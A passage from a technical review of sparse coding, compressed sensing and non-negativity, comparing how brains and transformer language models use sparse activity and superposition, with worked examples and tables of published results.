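non-zero entries. In the example μ is 0.8, so the limit is 1.125 and the guarantee covers one non-zero entry. *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (2012) lists several other conditions and notes that some special tables do better. If Φ consists of two sets of perpendicular columns side by side, for example, the sparsest solution is unique up to 1/μ non-zero entries, nearly twice as many.

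Coherence is easy to compute, but its guarantee requires many measurements. When N is larger than M, the columns cannot all be perpendicular. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give the classical lower limit:

μ ≥ √((N − M) / (M(N − 1)))

For K = 20, the guarantee requires μ to be below 1/39. With N = 10,000, even the best possible table needs more than 1,300 rows to meet that condition.

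The restricted isometry property leads to a much better result. It requires Φ to roughly preserve the length of every sparse signal:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Φz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If this holds for all signals with up to 2K non-zero entries and δ is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41), minimising the L1 norm recovers every signal with K non-zero entries. Small noise then causes only small errors. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-column example, δ is 0.8 for signals with two non-zero entries, yet the method still recovers every signal with one non-zero entry.

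Random tables have this property with high probability if

M > C · K log(N/K)

where C is a constant that depends on the type of table. For N = 10,000 and K = 20, K ln(N/K) is about 124. The number of unknowns matters little, since raising N to a million raises this figure only to 216. The real requirement is C times as large, so these figures show how M grows and not the exact number of measurements needed.

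Real signals are rarely exactly sparse. In *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011) proved that for general signals, which a sparse list can only approximate, no linear scheme can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. A sender who knows the signal could transmit the 20 largest values and their positions, which takes 40 numbers. Compressed sensing needs more numbers, but the sender does not have to find out which entries are large.

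### What non-negativity adds

If the entries of z cannot be negative, fewer solutions are possible. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They represent red, green and blue by three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so two measurements describe three amounts. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) has the same representation as a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two of the colours may be present, the representation determines the amounts. It would not determine them if amounts could be negative, because (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, −0.5) have the same representation.

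In 2005, Donoho and Tanner found the exact condition on Φ for minimising the L1 norm to recover every non-negative signal with up to K non-zero entries. The condition uses the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and the columns of Φ, plotted as points. This shape is a polytope, the general version of a polygon. Recovery works if and only if every set of K columns spans a face of the polytope. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, call this condition outward neighbourliness.

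The colours form a triangle around the origin, and a side joins each pair of corners, so the method recovers any two colours. In the earlier example, the shape's four corners are the origin and the three columns. The columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are opposite corners, so no side joins them, and the method fails for (3, 4, 0) even though both nonzero entries are positive.

For large random tables with half as many measurements as unknowns, Donoho and Tanner's calculations show that the method recovers most non-negative signals with up to about 0.56M non-zero entries, compared with about 0.38M for signed signals. Non-negativity therefore raises the limit considerably, but signals must still be sparse.

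### Recovery without a sparsity penalty

With some measurement matrices, the measurements can have only one non-negative solution, so minimizing the L1 norm is unnecessary. Suppose four lamps stand to the north, east, south and west of a sensor, which measures the total brightness, the difference between east and west, and the difference between north and south. If only one lamp or two neighbouring lamps are lit, no other non-negative brightnesses fit the three measurements. But if only the east and west lamps are lit, and are equally bright, the measurements are the same as when only the north and south lamps are lit at that brightness.

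The measurement of total brightness is essential here. Because brightness cannot be negative, the total is the L1 norm, so every possible solution has the same L1 norm. *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky, 2008) proves a general version, which requires that some weighted sum of the rows of Φ has only positive entries. The same weighted sum of the measurements then fixes a weighted total of z. Under this condition, a sufficiently sparse non-negative solution is the only non-negative solution, and how sparse it must be depends on a measure of coherence.

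Wang, Xu and Tang point out that a solution can be unique only if the rows meet the condition. The colours fail it, because adding equal amounts of red, green and blue doesn't change the measurements. Wang, Xu and Tang also found that, for random tables of zeros and ones, the number of non-zero entries in a unique solution can grow in proportion to the size of the problem.

Real measurements contain noise, and a method that only fits the data might fit the noise too. Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, gave conditions under which non-negative least squares avoids this. The method minimises the squared error over non-negative z, without a sparsity penalty. All the columns of Φ must lie on one side of a plane through the origin, which is the condition on the rows in geometric form, and they must be well away from that plane. If the columns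 have length 1, the margin τ, which measures this separation, is the distance from the origin to the smallest convex shape containing them.

Such columns cannot cancel when their weights are non-negative. If the entries of z add up to s, the weighted sum of the columns has a component of at least τs in one fixed direction. Random noise has only a small component in any one direction, so fitting it cannot require large entries. The margin has much the same effect as an L1 penalty.

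Perpendicular columns have a margin of only 1/√N. With such columns, if the true signal is zero and the measurements are pure noise, the method makes about half the entries of its estimate positive. Tables with random entries that average zero, which are standard in compressed sensing, are worse. Once N is more than about twice M, their columns almost certainly surround the origin, and non-negative combinations of them can fit any measurements. The method therefore does not work with these tables unless a penalty is added.

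Random matrices with only non-negative entries work well for sparse recovery. If the entries are uniform between 0 and 1, two scaled columns have an inner product of about 0.75, and the margin stays large however many columns there are. Slawski and Hein proved that a number of measurements proportional to K log N is then enough for recovery, with errors that grow at the same rate as those of the L1 method. The coherence guarantee would cover only signals with one non-zero entry when columns overlap this much.

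The result is relevant to excitatory pathways in the brain, where connections have positive weights and firing rates cannot be negative. Such a pathway meets the condition on the rows because the sum of its rows is positive for every neuron that has a connection. Whether the margin is large enough depends on how widely the connections overlap.

### When the dictionary is unknown

A brain area that receives signals from another does not come with a copy of Φ. It would have to learn both Φ and the signals from examples of y. In general this is impossible, because any invertible table B gives another solution with the same products:

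Y = ΦZ = (ΦB)(B⁻¹Z)

Here the columns of Y are the examples and the columns of Z are their signals. Non-negativity and sparseness can each rule out the alternatives. For example, non-negativity helps rule them out in the energy-minimising codes discussed earlier.

In 2003, Donoho and Victoria Stodden gave sufficient conditions for non-negative matrix factorisation to recover the parts that make up a set of images. They considered images made of several parts, each of which can take several positions. In each position, a part must light up at least one pixel that no other part or position does. The images must also include every combination of positions, much as the energy theorems require the factors to range freely.

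Donoho and Stodden tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer whose four limbs could each take four positions. NMF separated the 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso appeared in the limb patterns. The torso is in every drawing, so the data do not determine which pattern it belongs to. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives further theorems on when the factorisation is unique.

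Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that, for sparse signals with entries of either sign, the condition on Φ is the same whether or not Φ is known. Any two different signals with K non-zero entries must give different measurements. Given enough varied examples, any other dictionary and K-sparse codes that reproduce the data must then match the originals, apart from order and scale.

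The case K = 2 shows why. All examples that use patterns 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and all examples that use patterns 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of pattern 1. Enough examples determine every plane, and every pattern can then be found from where the planes meet.

The proof needs a very large number of examples. K + 1 random examples of every possible set of K active patterns are enough. For 10 patterns with 2 active, that is 3 × 45 = 135 examples. For 10,000 patterns with 20 active, it is nearly 10⁶³, more than any animal could see. Hillar and Sommer note that learning succeeds with far fewer examples in simulations, but the theorem does not explain why, nor does it guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the unique solution. A follow-up, *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), addresses noisy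 signals.

Hillar and Sommer illustrate the result with photographs. They used a random matrix to compress patches of 16 × 16 pixels to half as many numbers, then trained a sparse coding model on the compressed patches alone. The learned patterns looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated each unit's activity with the original patches, they found the edge-like patterns that sparse coding learns from uncompressed images, so the model had recovered the sparse code.

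### Full decoding and weighted sums

Minimising the L1 norm takes many steps. A circuit of competing neurons like Rozell's could do it, but a single neuron that receives y can do little more than add up its inputs with fixed weights and apply a threshold. Decoding this way needs more measurements than L1 minimisation does.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many. Their subject is language models, whose internal vectors may represent more features than they have dimensions, but the theorem applies to any linear code. Suppose a readout neuron with weights bᵢ tries to recover entry i. Its output is

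bᵢ · y = zᵢ (bᵢ · φᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ (bᵢ · φⱼ)

where φⱼ is column j of Φ. The first term is the wanted signal if bᵢ · φᵢ is 1. The rest is interference from the other active entries. The columns themselves may overlap, as long as each set of readout weights is nearly perpendicular to every other entry's column.

With random columns and M = 2,000, each overlap has a typical size of about 1/√2,000, or 0.022, and may be positive or negative. If 20 other entries are active with a strength of 1, their contributions partly cancel and add up to about √20 × 0.022 = 0.10. If all 20 contributions have the same sign, they add up to about 0.45. The typical interference grows with √K and the worst case with K. To keep the interference constant, M must grow in proportion to K for typical signals and to K² for the worst ones.

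| Decoding | Signals it must recover | Growth of M |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the L1 norm | Every K-sparse signal | K log(N/K) |
| Weighted sums | A typical K-sparse signal | K log N |
| Weighted sums | Every K-sparse signal | about K² log N |

Garg and colleagues proved that K² log N is enough for the worst case, and that no choice of columns and weights can reduce it by much more than a factor of log K. Adding a threshold to each readout neuron hardly helps.

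Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derived the figure for typical signals. Without noise, random columns are enough if

M ≥ (2K/ε²) ln(2N/p)

where ε is the largest acceptable error in any entry and p is the acceptable chance of failure. For N = 10,000, K = 20, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, M is about 2,300. "Typical" has a narrow meaning here, because the proof assumes that the columns point in random directions, independently of which entries are active. If entries that are often active together have similar columns, their interference will not cancel in this way.

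Ivanitskiy and colleagues reached matching conclusions for a readout that only has to identify which entries are active. This readout works for up to about M/log N active entries when they are chosen at random, but only about √M in the worst case.

An animal can probably tolerate rare failures, so the typical case seems more relevant. The exceptions would be inputs that are rare but dangerous to misread.

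### A sparse signal produces dense measurements

In compressed sensing, the signal z is sparse but the measurements y are dense. If 20 of the 10,000 entries of z are active and Φ is random, every measurement mixes all 20, and almost no measurement will be exactly zero. The theory is often cited in support of sparse activity in the brain, but if neurons carry the measurements, it predicts that their activity will be dense.

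The method works only if the measurements are dense, meaning that each one combines many entries of z. If each measurement recorded just one entry, and there were half as many measurements as entries, a signal with a single non-zero entry would be missed half the time. Dense measurements avoid this because every entry affects many of them.

A pair of ON and OFF neurons might carry each signed measurement. For a random Φ, the measurements follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero. Half of the neurons would be silent at any moment, and the sparseness measure S would be about 0.68, higher than the 0.62 that Vinje and Gallant found in V1 with their largest movies. A moderately high S is therefore not enough to show that a population carries the sparse signal itself, because a dense, compressed code can also produce one.

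Compression saves wiring rather than spikes. Sending the signal directly would take 10,000 fibres, with 20 active. If C were 4, sending about 500 mixed measurements through ON–OFF pairs would take 1,000 fibres, with 500 active. That is a tenth as many fibres but 25 times as many active ones. The first step in the case for sparse codes is that spikes use a lot of energy, while the third step saves wiring by using more spikes. Both can be true, but they favour different codes in different places.

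### Where the brain compresses and where it expands

Hillar and Sommer began with the problem of how brain areas communicate, given that usually only a small fraction of an area's neurons send long fibres to another area. They proposed that the sending area holds a large sparse pattern, the projecting neurons transmit a compressed version, and the receiving area learns a dictionary that restores the pattern. To learn the dictionary, the receiving area needs only to reconstruct the compressed signals it receives, without access to the original pattern.

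Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky discussed such uses of compressed sensing in a 2012 review of high-dimensional data in neuroscience. The proposal works only if the projecting neurons mix the activity of many others. If they were an ordinary sample of the local population, each carrying only its own entry of the sparse pattern, most of the pattern would be lost. If the proposal is right, projecting neurons should therefore fire more densely than their neighbours, and researchers could test this by recording from both groups.

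Some pathways in the brain narrow, such as those from the cortex to the basal ganglia, while others widen, such as those from the optic nerves to V1 and from a fly's roughly 50 odour channels to its Kenyon cells. Compressed sensing could describe the narrowing pathways, or a narrowing followed by an expansion. It doesn't explain an expansion alone, since a wider pathway could copy its inputs. The usual reasons for expanding, discussed earlier, are a larger dictionary and less overlap between patterns.

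Smell is the clearest case with both stages. An odour is a mixture of molecules, and probably only a few of the thousands of possible kinds are present in large amounts. Their concentrations cannot be negative, so z is both sparse and non-negative. Each receptor type responds to many kinds of molecule, as a row of Φ should. Humans have about 400 receptor types. If there were 10,000 kinds of molecule and 20 in an odour, the bound would be about 124C receptor types, which is within 400 if C is no more than about 3.

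A fly has only about 50 receptor types. Even if C were 1, the bound would allow it to identify at most 6 components out of 10,000, so flies probably do not recover the full list of molecules in complex odours.

The fly's later stages also resemble compressed sensing only partly. The projection neurons respond densely and the Kenyon cells sparsely, as the theory would suggest if the Kenyon cells recovered the sparse signal. But the Kenyon cells' nearly random inputs and the inhibition from APL do not compute which molecules are present, so an active Kenyon cell does not indicate a particular molecule. Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest that the resulting code can still label an odour for memory.

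The equation y = Φz is only an approximation for smell. Receptors saturate at high concentrations, and molecules can block one another's effects, so the response to a mixture is not always the sum of the responses to its components.

Vision fits the theorems less well. The retina has far more light-sensitive cells than the optic nerve has fibres, but each fibre carries information about a small patch of the image. Natural images are sparse in a dictionary of small edges, and a fibre that responds to one patch is unaffected by edges elsewhere. The retina's measurements are therefore much more local than the random mixtures in the theorems. The retina's compression seems to depend more on the similarity of neighbouring points, which Attneave and Barlow described, than on recovering a sparse signal from incomplete data.

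## Sparse activity and superposition in artificial networks

Researchers can read every value in an artificial network, whereas neuroscientists can record only a small sample of a brain's neurons. Counting a network's active units is therefore easy, but working out what they represent is much harder.

### Where values have a sign

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to the numbers already there. These numbers can be positive or negative and are rarely exactly zero.

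Feedforward layers, which process each token separately, contain most of a model's parameters. They expand each token's list of numbers into a larger set of hidden units, typically three to five times as many, and then compress the result back to the original size. In the original design, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, the function max(x, 0). Like a firing rate, the unit's value is never negative, and it is exactly zero whenever the weighted sum is negative.

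Most current models use gated layers instead. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums, u and g, passes g through a smooth function and multiplies the result by u. A common choice is SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ). A unit with u = −3 and g = 2 has the value −3 × 1.76 = −5.3. If g = −5, SiLU gives −0.03, which is close to zero but not exactly zero. Replacing SiLU with a ReLU brings back exact zeros, but the nonzero values can still be negative.

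| Part of the network | Negative values | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | yes | rare |
| Hidden units with a ReLU or squared ReLU | no | common |
| Gated hidden units with a smooth gate | yes | rare |
| Gated hidden units with a ReLU gate | yes | common |

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that single entries of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole stream, and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it, changes the numbers in the stream but not the model's behaviour. Non-negativity breaks this rotational symmetry in the energy-minimising codes. In a transformer, functions such as the ReLU break it for the hidden units, because they act on each unit separately.

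The argument that sparse activity saves the brain energy does not carry over directly to artificial networks, because graphics processors (GPUs) multiply whole tables of numbers at once, including the zeros. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* that programs that skip the zeros have often run slower than programs that multiply everything. Skipping zeros requires the processor to track where the nonzero values are, and GPU designers have optimised their hardware for dense tables. Ordinary training therefore does not penalise a network for having active units.

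### How many hidden units are active

In 2022, Zonglin Li and colleagues reported in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that standard training makes the hidden activations in transformers' feedforward layers substantially sparse, although nothing in the training objective rewards zeros.

More recent measurements agree. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model whose hidden units use a squared ReLU. On average, 92.7% of the hidden values were exactly zero, and the share never fell below 91.8% across 256 batches of text.

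Models with smooth gates have almost no exact zeros, so Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many values could be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. They kept the values largest in magnitude, up to a chosen share of the total absolute activity, and set the rest to zero. For example, the values (5, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.5) have a total absolute activity of 10, so keeping 80% leaves (5, −3, 0, 0, 0), which is 60% zeros. They looked for the highest percentage of zeros at which a model retained 99% of its accuracy.

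In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, larger models generally tolerated more zeros, and the hidden units tolerated more than the layers' inputs did. The limit also varied considerably between tasks. These results show that many small values are dispensable, but not that the units are silent. The image classifier built from macaque V1 recordings suggested that a brain could also lose many weak responses without much harm.

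The zeros can save memory even when they don't save computation. During training, a GPU has to store hidden values for later use. Zhu and colleagues stored only the positive values and a map of their positions. This cut memory per token by about 30% in Nemotron-H and added at most 1% to the running time at practical text lengths. Non-negativity saves a little more memory, since non-negative values don't need a sign bit. With 90% zeros, dropping that bit raises the compression ratio from 6.1 to 6.4.

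### Sparse activity that nobody asked for

About half of the hidden units in a ReLU network output zero before training. The weights start out random, so a unit's weighted sum is about as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Zhu and colleagues tracked a small language model of 162 million parameters through training and found that the share of zeros started at about 50% and quickly rose to 82%.

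The rise is harder to explain. If a unit's weighted sum follows a bell curve, its average needs to be only 0.9 standard deviations below the threshold to produce 82% zeros, and about 1.5 below to produce 93%. A modest downward push during training would be enough. Szatkowski and colleagues cite several theoretical accounts of what causes this push, and it may have more than one cause.

One plausible source of sparse activity is the data. A unit that detects something rare, such as a reference to a particular person, should stay at zero for most tokens. A threshold that keeps it at zero also stops weak, irrelevant inputs from reaching later layers.

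Training may also move a ReLU unit's weights so far that no input can bring its sum above zero, after which the unit stays silent permanently. Engineers call this a dying ReLU. A layer with many dead units has a high percentage of zeros, but the same few units represent every input. One cannot detect this from the average percentage of zeros, just as a high sparseness score can hide pseudosparseness in the cortex.

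### Language models trained to be sparse

Cetin and colleagues explicitly trained language models to have sparse activity. They used a ReLU gate in the models' gated layers and added an L1 penalty on the hidden values to the usual next-token prediction objective.

Their model with 1.5 billion parameters has 5,632 hidden units in each feedforward layer. With no penalty, an average of 911 were active and about 84% were zero. Mild penalties reduced the number of active units to a few dozen with essentially no loss of accuracy. Accuracy began to fall when fewer than about 0.5% of the units, or 28 per layer, were active. At the strongest penalty, an average of less than one unit per layer was active, but a few tokens still activated several hundred.

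The researchers then wrote GPU programs that skip the zeros efficiently and compared models of four sizes, using a penalty that left more than 99% of hidden values at zero. Accuracy in this table is the average over seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The other columns show the change relative to an ordinary model.

| Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, sparse | Speed in use | Energy per token | Training speed |
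|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

The gains are modest for a layer with 99% zeros. The program must compute every gate to identify the zeros, and Szatkowski and colleagues estimate that the gates take about a third of a feedforward layer's computation. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, are no sparser than before. All four models are also small by current standards, so the results do not show that the largest models would lose as little accuracy.

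The number of active units depended on the text. Fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "nlm", which usually come before something predictable, activated the fewest units. Words that are informative about a passage, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most, as did the first few tokens of a text. Barlow's 1961 scheme likewise assigned few impulses to common messages and many to rare ones. In this network, too, the designers had penalized activity.

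### How rare features come to share dimensions

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Superposition concerns what the activation values represent, and it does not require many of them to be zero.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work it out for features that are each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), independently of each other. The network can store one feature and treat the other as always absent. Its expected squared error is then p. Alternatively, it can store the difference

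h = f₁ − f₂

and read the features back as max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0). If only the first is present, h = 1 and the network recovers (1, 0). If only the second is present, h = −1 and it recovers (0, 1). The method fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h = 0. This happens with probability p² and causes an error of 1 for each feature, so the expected error is 2p².

| Probability of each feature | Error if one is dropped | Error if both share |
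|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Sharing becomes more useful as the features become rarer, because the chance that both are active at once falls faster than the chance that each is active. The ReLU is essential because a purely linear readout of h cannot explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

In this arrangement, two non-negative features share one signed channel, which is the reverse of an ON–OFF pair. A single neuron could encode two features this way only if it fired at a raised baseline, as the two-way neurons in V1 and V4 seem to. Its response would have the same ambiguity when both features appear together.

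### The toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find out whether they would discover such arrangements by themselves. Each input is a list x of n features. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

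With five features and two dimensions, the network represented more features when they were absent more often. When the features were always present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as directions forming a pentagon. A network without the ReLU represented only the two most important features, regardless of how often features were absent.

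The equations explain this behaviour. Representing a feature lowers the error, but if its direction overlaps another's, each feature causes a false signal in the other's readout. In a linear network, this interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains. With a ReLU, the cost depends on how many features are present. If only feature i is present, with value 1, the false signal for feature j is

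ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)

This is zero whenever the two directions point away from each other. A slightly negative offset also removes small positive overlaps, but it weakens the true signals.

Interference therefore causes little error as long as features mostly appear alone. If 20 independent features are each present 10% of the time, only 31% of the inputs that contain any features contain exactly one. That share rises to 91% if each feature is present 1% of the time.

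If three features are represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, one feature of strength 1 gives readouts of (1, −0.5, −0.5), which the ReLU corrects to (1, 0, 0). Two features of strength 1 give (0.5, 0.5, −1), so the network recovers both, but at half their strength. Three equal features cancel, like the three colours in the earlier example.

In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied:

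Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with no overlaps has D = 1. Each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon has D = 2/5. In the trained networks, the values of D clustered at such fractions and jumped between them as the features became rarer. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is specific to their toy model.

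The networks also tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together at right angles. Dorrell and colleagues found a similar rule for non-negative codes, in which mixing two factors saves energy if their extreme values never coincide.

The experimenters made the features rare in the data, so these networks are not evidence that the features of real text or images are rare. The compressed layer is not sparse, because each of its numbers mixes many features, as each measurement does in compressed sensing.

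Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are common in language models, and superposition is one explanation for them. Shi and colleagues describe others. Two features with orthogonal directions can each be spread over the same two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Random initial weights can also assign several features to one neuron, and training may leave them there even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

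### What later mathematics adds

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much superposition can help in a similar network. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and assumed features equally likely to be positive or negative. They measured how much the best network lowers squared error compared with one that always outputs zero.

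A network with d dimensions and no overlapping directions reduces the error by an amount proportional to pd, where p is the probability that a given feature is present. With overlapping directions and the power m, the reduction is proportional to pdᵐ when there are more than dᵐ features and they are very rare (p below about 1/dᵐ). For d = 10 and m = 3, the reduction grows from the equivalent of about 10 features to about 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

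The cube helps because it shrinks small overlaps much more than the true signal. In 10 dimensions, well-spread directions overlap by roughly 1/√10, or 0.32. Cubing turns 0.32 into 0.03 but leaves 1 unchanged. The ReLU and a negative offset also suppress small signals, so the result is probably relevant to Elhage and colleagues' networks, although the theorem does not cover them. The theorem's upper and lower bounds do not match for features that are less rare.

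Shi and colleagues report another condition that Adam Scherlis and colleagues derived in 2022 for a simpler quadratic model with independent features. In that model, sharing dimensions can be optimal only if the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is 1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so such features would have to be 0 more than two thirds of the time.

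Storing features is also easier than computing with them. For certain families of yes-or-no tasks, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit showed that a layer of width m can store exponentially many features but compute only m² new ones, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Identical features that look different

Superposition complicates comparisons between networks, and between networks and brains. A common method is to record two systems' responses to the same inputs, compute the similarity between each pair of responses within each system, and correlate the two sets of similarities. Each system's similarities form the matrix Q used in *Convex Efficient Coding*. Q stays the same when a code is rotated but changes when the same features are compressed differently.

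In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) considered two networks that represent the same n features with m units each, through independent random mixtures. They calculated that the expected similarity score is about m/(m + n). For 1,000 features and 100 units, this is only 0.09, although the features are identical and, if sparse enough, fully recoverable.

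The scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. If two networks share only half of their features, their expected score is half what it would be if they shared all of them. With 300 units each and 1,000 features, that halved score is about 0.12, which is still higher than the expected score for the two smaller networks that share all their features.

In simulations, Liu and colleagues recovered the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activity as a sparse code. When they gave the autoencoders the true features during training, similarity returned to nearly 1. Autoencoders trained only on the compressed activity recovered much of the lost similarity.

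The researchers also tested two pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of layers, one model's sparse code predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. This is weaker evidence of superposition because they trained the autoencoders partly to rebuild each model's activity from the other model's code. A larger, nonlinear code trained to do this might predict better even without superposition.

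The calculation assumes that the mixtures are unrelated, which may be wrong for networks with similar designs or for the brains of related animals. Still, a low score is poor evidence that two systems represent different things. Comparing the tuning of individual units instead does not solve the underlying problem, because each unit may mix several features.

### Non-negative networks and the sense of self-motion

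In *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* (2024), Oliver Layton and Scott Steinmetz tested whether networks trained to judge self-motion accurately match the tuning of neurons in the motion area MSTd as closely as Beyeler and colleagues' NMF model, which only reconstructs its inputs.

Layton and Steinmetz trained their networks on 6,030 simulated flow patterns, most of which combined movement in any direction with rotation. The main design was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. All the networks used ReLUs, so their hidden activity was non-negative. In some versions, most of the weights also had to be non-negative, so one hidden unit could not inhibit another. Some versions had an L1 penalty on the weights, whereas Cetin and colleagues penalized activity.

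On new patterns, the standard network's estimates of movement direction were off by an average of 5.5 degrees. Networks with non-negative weights were much less accurate, and a linear readout of the NMF model had about twice the direction error of those networks. Inhibition probably helps here because rotation and movement add up in the flow pattern, so a network has to discount one to estimate the other. When the patterns contained only rotation, or only movement within 45 degrees of straight ahead, every model's average error was a few degrees or less. Beyeler and colleagues had tested their model on simple patterns like these.

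Non-negativity may not explain NMF's inaccuracy. Layton and Steinmetz replaced NMF with principal component analysis, which allows negative values, and it did about as badly with the same number of components. Both methods compress the input to 64 numbers without regard to the task, and both relied on a linear readout, while the networks learned several nonlinear layers for the task. Comparing the networks with non-negative weights to the standard network is fairer, since they had the same task.

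The NMF model nevertheless matched MSTd neurons better in almost every comparison of tuning. For example, it came closest to the neurons' distribution of preferred directions and to the range of directions over which they respond. Many units in the standard network preferred backward movement, and some had several peaks in their response to rotation, whereas the recorded neurons typically had one. Units in networks with non-negative weights also tended to have one peak, but these networks matched the neurons less well than NMF overall.

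Not every measure favoured NMF. This table gives the percentage of units whose preferred direction of movement was within 30 degrees of each axis.

| | Sideways | Forward or backward | Up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTd neurons | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Standard network | 13% | 8% | 25% |
| Network with non-negative weights | 42% | 3% | 36% |
| NMF | 7% | 0.4% | 44% |

Many networks also had few responsive units left to compare. In the last hidden layer, 7% of the standard network's units responded to no test pattern. This rose to 53% with non-negative weights and 99% with an added L1 penalty, which left only 27 responsive units for some comparisons. Every NMF unit responded to at least one pattern.

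The results are good evidence that training for accuracy on this task is not enough to produce MSTd-like tuning. They don't show that non-negativity is what was missing, because NMF also differs from the networks in its objective, depth and, in most cases, input. Constraining a network's weights to be non-negative made some of its properties more like the brain's and others less so.

### Pressures that brains and networks share

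A transformer's residual stream, like a nerve pathway, has a limited number of dimensions in which to carry everything that later stages need. The feedforward layers expand this dense, narrow stream into a wider and often sparser set of units. Hillar and Sommer's proposal for communication between brain areas is similar, but a feedforward layer computes its hidden values in a single step and does not search for the sparsest description of its input.

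The rarity of features is a property of the world, so it affects any system that learns from the same kind of data. Elhage and colleagues note that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, just as most places in an image do not contain a dog's head. When few features are present at once, those that share dimensions rarely interfere with each other, in both biological and artificial networks.

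Biological neurons respond variably to the same input, while a trained artificial network normally gives the same values each time, and its "noise" is interference from other features. A threshold helps against both kinds of noise because it removes small unwanted signals, and it also keeps many units silent. Shi and colleagues report that adding random noise during training can preserve artificial neurons that respond to several features, even when the network has room to separate those features.

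Memory capacity may also favor sparse activity in both brains and artificial networks. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) cites a classic result on networks that store pairs of on/off patterns by strengthening connections between active units. These networks store the most patterns when only about log₂ n of their n units are active, or about 12 of 5,632. This argument does not depend on energy. The formula may not apply to transformers, which learn differently, although some researchers describe their feedforward layers as memories.

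Energy is the clearest difference between brains and artificial networks, because an active hidden unit in an ordinary network uses no more energy than an inactive one. Engineers can choose to penalize activity or to save computation with programs that skip zeros. Ramos and colleagues contrast the brain's sparse codes with dense ones in deep learning. That contrast is fair for the residual stream, but hidden layers with ReLUs can be very sparse even without a penalty or zero-skipping.

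A transformer's residual stream can take both positive and negative values, and opposite pairs of features depend on this, while a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative. Whittington and colleagues found that non-negativity combined with an energy penalty can make trained networks separate factors into different units, but most of a current transformer has neither constraint.

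## Sparse autoencoders as a test of the idea

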